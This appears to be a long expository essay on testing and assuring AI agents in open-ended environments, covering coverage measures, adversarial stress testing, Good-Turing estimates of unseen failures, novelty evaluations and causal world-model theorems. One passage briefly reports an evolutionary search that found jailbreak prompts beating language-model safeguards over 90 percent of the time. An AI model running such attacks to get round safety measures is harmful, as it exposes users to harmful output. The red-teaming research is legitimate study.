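Suppose a tester has run an agent through 100 simulated weeks on the 14-substation grid, with at least one week from every month and none with a line out of service. The same tests cover 12 out of 12 cases if the tester sorts conditions by month, but 0 out of 20 if the tester sorts them by which single line is out of service.

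A description, in this sense, is a rule that sorts conditions into classes. The tester can then count the classes reached, or weight each one by p_c, the probability that the agent meets class c in use:

- coverage by count = classes tested / all classes
- coverage by weight = Σ p_c over the classes tested

Coverage by count and coverage by weight can differ greatly. If 3 classes out of 1,000 make up 99 percent of ordinary operation, testing only those gives 0.3 percent coverage by count and 99 percent by weight. The standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards from driving systems that work as designed but were not designed well enough, sorts scenarios into areas on a diagram. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk.

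### Sampling settings and combining them

The simplest way to cover a space is to draw every setting at random from the task distribution. A kind of storm that occurs in one week out of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 independently drawn weeks. Random draws mostly repeat common conditions, which is useful for estimating the average but inefficient for finding rare failures. They also can't produce a storm if the distribution leaves storms out, however many draws the tester makes.

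Software testers often use a different method, which is to cover every combination of a few settings at a time. Suppose a grid test has three settings: demand is high or low, a line is up or down, and a sensor reports on time or late. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Demand | Line | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Up | Late |
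| 2 | High | Down | On time |
| 3 | Low | Up | On time |
| 4 | Low | Down | Late |

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty settings with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations but only 760 pairs of values, and eight well-chosen tests cover all 760. Random tests would also do reasonably well, since after 24 of them the expected number of uncovered pairs is below one.

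But the four tests in the table never combine high demand, a lost line and a late sensor. An agent that fails only when all three occur together would pass every test, despite full pairwise coverage. Covering every triple would catch this failure but could still miss one that requires four settings. The method also requires the tester to divide continuous settings into bands, so it can miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of demand. It ignores the order of events unless the tester makes order a setting.

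In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) combine whole tasks instead of settings. Their test suite, Minecraft Universe, uses the video game Minecraft, in which players explore, mine and build in a generated world. It starts from 3,452 basic tasks, such as mining stone or hunting a sheep, in 11 categories. Each basic task specifies only a goal. A language model chooses the weather, terrain and equipment, and the game's simulator checks that the resulting setup runs. Testers can join tasks with "and", "or" and "then", or add constraints, so the number of possible tasks is unlimited. There are 11.9 million ways to pick one basic task followed by a different one.

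The main experiment used 35 tasks, 30 of them basic, and a larger one used 150, 90 of them basic. Those 90 are 2.6 percent of the basic list, and no finite number of tests is a measurable share of an unlimited supply. Testing so few tasks is reasonable for comparing four agents, but the number of available tasks is then no evidence of coverage.

A basic task can also be too broad to treat as a single class. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent called GROOT six tasks, each in a simple and a hard version, and had a vision-language model score its progress from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.50 on the simple versions to 0.36 on the hard ones, and the score for sleeping in a bed fell from 0.85 to 0.50. In the simple version of that task, the bed stands in front of the agent on an open plain. In the hard version, both are inside a house, where GROOT sometimes opened a chest instead or walked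 out of the door. The figures are rough, since each score averages only ten runs and progress on mining iron ore rose slightly. Still, a tester who marked "sleep in bed" as covered after the simple version would have missed a real weakness.

### One hard case in every cell

A tester can also divide the space by type of situation and look for the worst case of each type. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, does this with a method called MADRID, built on an evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites:

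1. Choose a few features of a situation, divide their range into cells, and put random situations in some of the cells.
2. Pick a stored situation and change it slightly.
3. Run the agent in the new situation and estimate its regret.
4. Find the cell where the new situation belongs. Store it there if the cell is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the current occupant.

ACCEL also edits stored conditions and keeps those with high regret, but conditions that expose a single severe weakness could fill its whole store. In MADRID, they can fill only the cells where that weakness occurs.

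Samvelyan applied the method to TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football and had beaten earlier systems by a wide margin. A situation consists of the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The position of the ball determines the cell, out of 160 that cover the pitch. To estimate regret, MADRID uses a reference team π_R in place of the unknown best policy:

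estimated regret = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T),

where π_T is TiZero and V(A, B) is 1 if team A scores first, −1 if team B does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. In words, it is how much better the reference team does against TiZero from that position than TiZero does against itself. There were 51 reference teams, namely 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs that come with the game. Each had its own copy of the pitch, for a total of 8,160 cells.

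From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams. From the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team outperformed it about 90 percent of the time and scored against it about 70 percent of the time. TiZero made several kinds of mistakes, some of which a human beginner quickly learns to avoid. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside and shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an opponent who ran slowly could get past three of them and score. In attack, it shot from narrow angles and kept the ball when a teammate was better placed.

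MADRID selects positions where the agent does badly, regardless of how often play would reach them, so the percentages are not failure rates for a match. Selection also inflates the scores, because football is partly luck and MADRID averages each estimate over only four repetitions. If a reference team's true chance of scoring from some position is 30 percent, it will score in all four repetitions about once in 120 evaluations, and the archive keeps that evaluation. The errors are more convincing than the rates, since anyone can watch the recordings.

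A full archive shows that the search found a situation in every part of the pitch, but not that it found every kind of mistake. Each cell keeps only one situation per reference team, so an own goal can replace an offside pass, and the grid doesn't distinguish the two. Samvelyan identified the kinds of mistake by looking at the worst cases. If the grid had used other features, such as the distance between defenders, the same search might have found other weaknesses.

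Samvelyan also used MAP-Elites on language models, with ten categories of harmful request on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other. The search found prompts that worked against every model tested, with success rates above 90 percent. Here people had written both lists in advance, so the grid had no cell for an attack in an eleventh style.

### Searching for failures

To find failures, a tester can drop the cells and search directly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* why random testing is a poor way to do this. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, which took about 300,000 runs. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester with 10,000 random runs would have a 91 percent chance of seeing no fall, and even with 300,000 runs, as many as training took, the chance would be about 6.5 percent.

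One remedy is to train a program to predict which starting positions are dangerous, but it would need many examples of falls. Uesato and colleagues got them from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. They then drew a batch of starting positions at random, ran the finished agent from the one the program rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. This took a median of 33 runs. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 runs instead of about 1,000.

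A tester can concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate how often the agent fails in use, by weighting each failure. If condition x has probability p(x) in use and the tester draws it with probability q(x), a failure under x gets weight p(x)/q(x). Suppose storms occur in 1 percent of weeks, but the tester puts them in 100 of 200 tests. Each storm test has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the agent fails in 20 storm tests and no others, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 200, or 0.2 percent. Random testing would have included about two storms. With this kind of weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

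The weights require a known task distribution. If storms occur in 3 percent of weeks, the true figure in the example is 0.6 percent, and the test results would not reveal the mistake. Uesato and colleagues state that the predictor also relies on weak agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If late training introduces a new weakness, the predictor has no examples of it and may steer the search elsewhere.

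Many failures depend on a sequence of events rather than a starting position. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. The method keeps the system under test fixed and trains an adversary to choose the disturbances at each step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. The adversary's reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn a lower reward. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary receives a further penalty that grows with the system's distance from failure. The probability term matters because almost any vehicle will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment, and a list of such crashes is of little use to an engineer.

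Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 between three. These are not accident rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In some encounters with three aircraft, the system told all of them to climb at the same rate, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of that fault and were working on it.

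The search found no failure in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Either no sequence of disturbances leads to a failure, or one exists and the search missed it. Lee and colleagues note that formal proof methods can settle this for a simplified model but have difficulty with large, complex systems.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) moved the method from aircraft to cars and, by searching with deep reinforcement learning, found failures that were more likely to occur. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships. For robots whose conditions stay fixed during a run, *ROBOGATE* (2026) instead concentrates tests near the boundary between settings where the robot succeeds and those where it fails.

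Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a harder trial in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation, while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The tests varied only the error in the truck's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, which puts its collision rate under this model of sensor error below about 0.15 percent.

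The trained adversary from adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. That figure measures the adversary's skill rather than the truck's safety, and the adversary tended to repeat one pattern of error. Warner and colleagues also used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The other five are probably more useful to an engineer than hundreds of repetitions of one unlikely crash.

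Recent methods build variety into the search. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, sort the scenarios already tested into clusters and favour new ones that lie between or outside them. Among those, they select the ones likely to cause a failure. On driving, robot-arm and walking tasks, their method found up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of tests, including severe ones that the others missed. But the distance between scenarios depends on how a program encodes them. In the walking task, each scenario was three numbers, the components of a four-legged robot's target velocity. Two runs with the same target velocity, one on a dry floor and one on a wet floor, would count as the same scenario.

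### Estimating what remains unseen

None of these methods directly estimates how much the tests have missed. A formula from the 1950s does. I. J. Good published it and credited it to Alan Turing. If s types appear exactly once among n records, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next record is of a new type is

s / n.

For example, if 40 of 1,000 recorded disturbances are of types that occurred only once, the next disturbance has about a 4 percent chance of being a new type.

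A record would surprise someone who had seen only the other 999 if none of them shared its type. This is true of exactly the 40 records whose type occurs once, so leaving out each record in turn gives a surprise rate of 40/1,000. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) use this leave-one-out argument to show both why the formula works for independent draws and how it can fail.

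The estimate needs no list of possible disturbance types and no assumption about how many there are. This suits it unusually well to open-ended environments, where a log of real disturbances can contain types that no designer thought of. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it to software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. In software testing, it estimates the chance that the next automatically generated input will make a program do something new.

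Even so, the estimate is easy to misread because it depends on what counts as a type. If the engineers file every disturbance under "line", "generator" or "other", no type will occur just once and the estimate will be zero. If they treat each combination of weather, location and equipment as a type, nearly every record will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 percent. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the 4 percent may be harmless oddities or blackouts.

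A low estimate is also less reassuring than it looks. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends s/n as a cautious figure for deciding when to release software. It is cautious on average, but the estimate from a single sample may be too low. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent against a true value of 27.7 percent, yet it was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of samples. Relative error matters more when the probability is very small, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the estimate's relative error may not shrink to zero even with unlimited independent data.

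The formula also assumes that records are independent, and disturbances on a grid often come in runs. In an example from Pananjady and colleagues, there are a million equally likely types, but each record has a 99 percent chance of repeating the previous type and is otherwise a fresh draw. A log of 1,000 records will contain about 11 types, so almost everything remains unseen. But because types come in long runs, hardly any type appears exactly once, and the estimate of the unseen share is around 0.01 percent. A longer log doesn't fix the problem if there are still far more types than records.

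Their correction leaves out a window of neighbouring records instead of a single one, and checks whether a record's type appears anywhere outside the window. This works if the window is longer than the stretch over which records depend on each other. But dependent records contain less information than independent ones. If the dependence lasts for about 100 records, a log of 1,000 is worth roughly ten independent records.

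No such correction helps if the distribution changes. Suppose the 1,000 records date from before a grid installed a new kind of power converter, and 5 percent of disturbances now involve faults that only these converters have. The probability that the next disturbance is new is then 0.95 × 4% + 5% = 8.8%, but the estimate from the old log is still 4%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate a snapshot, valid for the software in its present state. Even a repair can make the estimate out of date. They compare a defect to a closed door that keeps users from reaching whatever lies behind it until someone fixes the defect. Similarly, an agent that always causes a blackout on Monday never encounters Tuesday's problems until its developer repairs it.

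Finally, the estimate describes the process that produced the records. Böhme's records come from a program that generates inputs, and those of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas come from users. The same 4 percent therefore means that the next generated input will probably be familiar in the first case, and that the next user's problem will probably be familiar in the second. For a grid agent, the estimate from a log of simulated weeks is the chance that the simulator will produce something new, which may be close to zero even though the real grid can still produce many events that are not in the log.

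### Learned generators of rare scenes

A learned simulator is trained on recordings, such as video from cars, rather than programmed by hand, and it generates new scenes that resemble them. Developers of self-driving vehicles value these simulators because dangerous scenes are rare on the road and unsafe to stage. They hope that a model that has learned how traffic looks and moves can generate scenes that no car has recorded.

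Whether a learned model can generate new situations depends on what "new" means. New combinations are the easy case. A model trained on scenes with snow and scenes with overturned trucks can plausibly generate an overturned truck in snow. MADRID and pairwise testing also produce new combinations, and by simpler means, but only within settings that somebody has listed, whereas a learned model can combine elements that nobody listed.

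A generator can also go beyond its training data if something outside it supplies feedback. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a model on the whole distribution of sensor errors that lead to a collision at an intersection, instead of collecting single cases. Warner and colleagues' diffusion model was first trained on 500 random runs, which probably included no collisions, since 2,000 such runs produced none. In each round, the method kept the 30 percent of runs in which the truck came closest to the other vehicle, retrained the model on those, and drew new samples. After a few rounds, the model was generating errors that caused collisions. The new information came from the driving simulator, which calculated how each pattern of errors would affect the truck.

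A learned model used as a simulator might draw a flooded road convincingly from pictures of floods, but if no recorded car ever drove through deep water, the data contain no evidence of how the brakes would respond. The model will still generate a response, so either a crash or a safe passage in such a scene may be an artefact. Parashar and colleagues describe this problem for simulators and other substitutes for the real system. Failures in the substitute often don't occur in the real system, which can also fail severely in scenarios that looked safe in the substitute. They propose running some of the scenarios on the real system and using the results to correct the predictions. This is feasible for testing a robot dog, but hardly for scenarios that involve a flood or a blackout.

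Language models that write test scenarios make cruder mistakes, which are easier to catch. In Minecraft Universe, the model that sets up the tasks might put only cows in the field for a sheep hunt. Zheng and colleagues have the model review its own work and then run the setup in the game, which rejects commands it cannot execute. No equivalent check exists for a scene that runs but gets the physics wrong.

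Generated scenes also have the wrong frequencies for measuring coverage. *NOVA* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that generate candidate discoveries. Applied to a generator's output, the Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the same generator will next produce something not yet in the batch. If a generator kept producing the same few scenes, this estimate would soon fall to zero, and the generator would appear to have complete coverage.

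As with agents, a developer can test a learned simulator more directly by withholding one kind of event from training, such as burst tyres, and comparing its simulations of that event with the recordings. A close match would be good evidence that the simulator can handle events of similar novelty. It would be weaker evidence about events that no one has recorded, because the developer can only withhold events that are already in the data.

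### Extending the description after each surprise

All these methods are open to the objection that coverage of a described space gives no information about what the description omits. In the three-setting example, a tester could run all eight combinations and learn nothing about a stuck switch. Coverage would be 100 percent whether the missing settings were trivial or fatal, so the tester couldn't tell from the figure whether anything important had been left out.

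Engineers reply that a description can be revised, and the driving standard builds revision into its procedure. It sorts scenarios into four classes, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as making the unknown, hazardous class as small as possible. Developers test the known hazards, search for unknown ones, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release they keep watching for new problems, which go back into the same process (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023) and so become known scenarios.

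This works well if a few hazards cause most of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it may not work if the hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that many very rare hazards together make up much of the risk. For example, two hypothetical fleets of cars might each meet an unknown hazard once every 1,000 miles on average. The first fleet faces 100 hazards, each of which turns up once in 100,000 miles, so after a million miles the developer has almost certainly met and fixed all of them. The second faces a million hazards, each of which turns up once in a billion miles, so after a million miles the developer has fixed about 1,000 of them and 99.9 percent of the risk remains.

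The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish these fleets. Each will have logged about 1,000 events. In the first fleet, nearly every hazard will have turned up several times, so the estimated chance that the next event is new is close to zero. In the second, nearly every event will be the only one of its kind, so the estimate will be close to 100 percent. The developer has to keep logging a hazard after fixing it, because otherwise every hazard appears only once and the estimate is high for both fleets. Extending the description answers the objection convincingly if this estimate falls over time, but only weakly if it stays high.

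Even a falling estimate is based on surprises that have already happened, and the method works only if there have been enough of them. A car company can log thousands of near misses and learn from them with little harm. A grid operator can do the same with small disturbances, but it has very few blackouts to learn from, and the first of a new kind may be the one that matters. A developer in that position has good reason to care whether the agent can notice an unfamiliar condition and cope with it the first time.

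## Knowledge, adaptation and recovery when conditions are new

Suppose a technician replaces a relay, the device that disconnects a power line to stop it from overheating, and mistakenly sets it to disconnect the line at 80 percent of its thermal limit. The agent that helps run the grid has only seen lines trip when they were overloaded. On a hot afternoon the line reaches 85 percent and trips, for a reason that neither the agent nor its designer foresaw.

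A robust agent might be unaffected by new conditions, notice them, adapt its policy, or recover after its performance has dropped. It can have any one of these abilities without the other three.

One agent keeps so much spare capacity on the other lines that nobody loses power. But it doesn't notice that the trip was unusual, so it reconnects the line, which trips again the next afternoon. Another agent calculates that a trip at 85 percent was almost impossible and alerts the control room within five minutes, but it keeps switching as before and overloads a neighbouring line. An agent that only adapts also overloads the neighbouring line, and part of a town loses power until engineers restore it. From then on, the agent keeps the original line below 80 percent. It can do this without detecting a change, by avoiding actions that had bad results. An agent that only recovers also blacks out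 part of the town, restores power in half an hour, and makes the same mistake the next day.

Engineers call the ability to recover "resilience". One way to measure it is to add up the performance lost between the disturbance and full recovery. A grid that loses 10 percent of its load for ten hours loses 100 percent-hours, and one that loses 60 percent for one hour loses 60. The short outage scores better on this measure, although it cuts off six times as much load. Customers with two hours of battery power would also prefer the short outage, because their batteries would outlast it. A factory that has to scrap a batch after any interruption would prefer the long one, because it would be less likely to lose power.

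### Scoring detection and reaction

Kejriwal and Thomas observe that people often handle unexpected changes robustly but not optimally. SAIL-ON, the US defence programme on novelty, aimed to give agents a similar ability. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, it wanted systems that would recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt their response and update their model of the world.

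DARPA divided the work so that the agents' developers did not write their own tests. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes how some teams built generators of novelties and others built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate them. A working group within the programme drew up a common list of eight kinds of novelty, including new objects, actions, rules, goals and events. Developers therefore had some idea of what kinds of novelty to expect, but did not know the specific novelties their agents would face.

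*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results from one of these evaluations, which used the board game Monopoly. An evaluator with separate DARPA funding ran trials of 100 games, each against three simple opponents. At some point in a trial, the evaluator changed the game, and the change lasted for the rest of the trial.

With no change, the agent won 76 percent of its games. In one set of hard trials, it detected only 32 percent of the changes but won 82 percent of its games. In another, it detected 48 percent of the changes, while no competitor detected more than 24 percent. Yet it won only 29 percent of its games there, compared with 43 percent for the best competitor and the 25 percent that each of four equal players would win on average. So an agent can cope with changes it doesn't detect, and the agent that detects the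 most changes may not win the most games.

Even a low false-alarm rate can give an agent a poor detection score. *NovPhy*, which uses SAIL-ON's measures, counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports novelty after the change and never before it. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each of 39 ordinary games before the change has a 32 percent chance of raising at least one, so it can get at most 68 percent of trials right even if it never misses a change. A grid agent that checks every five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would interrupt the control room about twice a week. A second measure, detection delay, is the average number of changed tasks the agent needs before it reports the change, and the best possible value is 1.

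*NovPhy* measures adaptation by the area under the agent's success curve after the change, which combines how well the agent copes at first with how well it learns. An agent that passes 70 percent of tasks throughout has the same area as one that passes 40 percent of the first ten and all of the next ten. The agent that improves is the better choice if the change is permanent, and the steady one is better if the change lasts only a day. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) also lists an asymptotic measure, for performance once learning has levelled off, which would separate the two agents. In its example mission, a win scores 1, a failure scores 0, and an agent that understands the novelty only well enough to abort scores 0.5. This rule is sensible where stopping is safe. An agent running a power grid cannot shut the grid down to be safe, but it can hand control to a person.

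These tests were unusually careful about who knew what. But each Monopoly trial had only one lasting change, so an agent could treat everything before it as normal. In an open-ended environment, changes keep coming, and the agent has to keep revising what it treats as normal without becoming so tolerant of variation that it stops noticing new changes.

### What a robust agent has to know

Whether an agent copes when it first meets new conditions depends partly on what it learned beforehand, which ordinary tests may not reveal. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. For one agent, the reward was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. The other trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position. In mazes that kept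 the link between floor and reward, both found the reward about 99 percent of the time. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, the agent with varied training still found it 99.6 percent of the time, but the other fell to about 50 percent because it had learned to follow the floor.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general result about such cases. An agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities, so it predicts what will happen if someone forces a variable to take a new value. The theorem has five main premises:

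1. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the list of variables includes every common cause.
2. The agent makes one decision, which affects its utility (its score) but not the environment variables that the utility depends on.
3. No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.
4. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. Random mixtures of such interventions also count.
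5. The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its expected utility is within δ of the best achievable under every one of them.

Anyone who knows the variables, the utility function and the agent's policy under each shift can then work out a causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. This holds for almost all environments that meet the premises, and the exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences.

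A two-variable example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent decides each hour whether to start a reserve generator, without seeing the state of the grid. The variables are whether a relay is sending a signal and whether a line is out. In 100 hours of invented records, both happened in 9 hours, the signal alone in 1, the outage alone in 1, and neither in 89. The signal may cause outages by opening a switch, or outages may set off the signal, and the records fit both explanations equally well.

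Running the reserve gives a utility of 8 whether or not the line is in service. Going without it gives 10 if the line is in service and 0 if it is out. A technician then forces the signal on. If signals cause outages, the line is out with probability 0.9, so going without the reserve has an expected utility of 1, and the agent should start it. If outages cause signals, forcing the signal does not affect the line, which is out with its usual probability of 0.1. Going without the reserve then has an expected utility of 9, and the agent should leave it off. If the agent always chooses well, we can tell from its choice which explanation is right.

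To recover the probabilities too, the technician can mix interventions. With probability q the technician forces the signal on, and otherwise holds the line in service. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If p is the chance of an outage when the signal is forced on, the average advantage of going without the reserve is

q(2 − 10p) + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 10pq.

This is zero at q = 0.2/p, where a perfect agent switches from one decision to the other. If it switches at q = 0.22, p must be about 0.9. (When p is below 0.2 the agent never switches, so the technician mixes in an intervention that takes the line out instead.) Repeating the procedure with the signal forced off gives the outage probability for that case, and if the two probabilities differ, the signal influences the line. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one cause at a time.

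If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.2, it may switch a little early or late, and the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for such shifts.

### New goals instead of new conditions

The follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always observe the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.

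The proof again relies on forced choices. To learn how often a switch closes on command, an observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can commit to the switch closing at most k times in n attempts, or to it closing more than k times. The observer then varies k. If the switch closes 70 percent of the time and n is 100, a competent agent will change its commitment near k = 70. For a transition with true probability P, the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

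|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when P is one half. For a transition that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence and still be badly wrong about rare events, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for blackouts, which are rare. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no model.

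In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average regret was low. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved versions for average regret, for agents that choose partly at random, and for agents that see only part of the environment.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new conditions than with new goals. If two variables change at the same time, the agent generally can't tell from the transition probabilities which one causes the other. It can pursue any goal without knowing which is the cause, until somebody intervenes on one of the variables.

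### How far the theorems reach

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that both theorems treat the agent as a map from a known task or condition to a policy. It may seem unrealistic that the agent always knows which shift has occurred, but Richens and Everitt have a good answer. An agent that copes without being told the shift could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the information. Coping without being told therefore requires at least as much knowledge as coping when told.

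The restriction to a known set of variables is more serious. If the relay's setting is not among them, the agent's causal model has a fixed link between loading and trips, and its predictions will be wrong after the technician's visit unless someone tells the agent how the link has changed. Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that add variables. An agent that could also handle those shifts would still need the causal model, but the model would not be enough. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The agent keeps a running estimate of both the state and which shift has occurred, which helps when the true shift is among the possibilities it considers.

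The theorems imply that no training method could learn the right decision for every shift from records like the 100 hours above, or from a million more hours of the same kind, because such records leave the direction of causation open. This limit answers a sceptic who might call the result trivial because a table listing those decisions would count as containing a causal model. The theorems concern information, however, and Richens and colleagues say that theirs does not show whether an agent uses the model to plan.

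This also shows that the theorems are limited as advice, because they establish what success requires but not how to achieve it. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it can't learn one that its data don't determine. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that learning such a model was practically intractable when an agent had only correlated, low-level sensor readings and few chances to intervene. Grid operators are in a similar position, since they can't disconnect lines at random to see what happens.

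Causal knowledge should at least make later learning faster. The technician changed one mechanism, so an agent with a causal model has only one threshold to relearn, while an agent that learned correlations may have to revise many. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) only partly confirms this for simple two-variable models. The causal model adapted much faster when the intervention was on the cause.

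### Learning the rules during the test

DeepMind's AdA (2023) was an early demonstration of fast adaptation. It had several attempts at each task in a simulated world. The world reset between attempts but AdA kept its memory, so it could use early attempts to discover hidden rules, such as what happens when two objects touch, and later ones to exploit them. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed during testing. On tasks it had never trained on, it improved within a few attempts, roughly as fast as people did. However, the same simulator supplied the training tasks and the rules for the new ones, so AdA had already practised learning similar rules.

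General-purpose language models can now do this in games that their developers did not build. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, uses turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, became the first to reach 100 percent in November, though users still described failures elsewhere.

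The scores depend heavily on memory. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Its best score was 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found a similar effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had passed the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

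Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher figure to the harness. That seems only partly right, because the harness, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves conclusions that the model still has to reach itself. Even so, a grid operator who changed how an agent stored its history could lose much of the agent's ability to adapt.

Smaller systems can adapt in this way too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 percent on a public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics processor and no internet access. The system tested guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its developers did not train any weights on the test games.

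These results settle whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but they provide less evidence about the other abilities. ARC-AGI-3 players know from the start that the rules are unfamiliar, so the test does not measure whether an agent notices when familiar rules stop working. The games also pause while the player thinks, and people can solve all of them.

Lv and colleagues measured something closer to the relay problem, using language-model agents that lost access to tools they had trained with. They scored adaptation as e^(−(m − 1)), where m is the number of times the agent makes the same invalid call. An agent scores 1 if it switches after one failure, 0.37 after two, and 0.14 after three. The steep penalty suits a setting where each repeated mistake does serious harm.

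### When adapting is dangerous

If an agent keeps learning after deployment, the assurance from 10,000 tests without a failure applies only to the version tested. If it updates its policy every night, the same assurance for each version takes 10,000 new tests a night, or about 3.65 million a year. A fast simulator might be able to run that many. But the update may be a response to something the simulator doesn't contain, such as the faulty relay, and then the tests provide the least evidence about the behaviour that has changed.

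Freezing the weights doesn't remove the problem, because an agent like Frieder's changes its behaviour through its notes. A developer can test it with empty notes, but not with the notes it will have written after six months in service. It is safer to restrict what the agent can change, for example by letting it lower its limit on a power line but never raise it. Even lowering a limit has side effects, because the power then flows through other lines.

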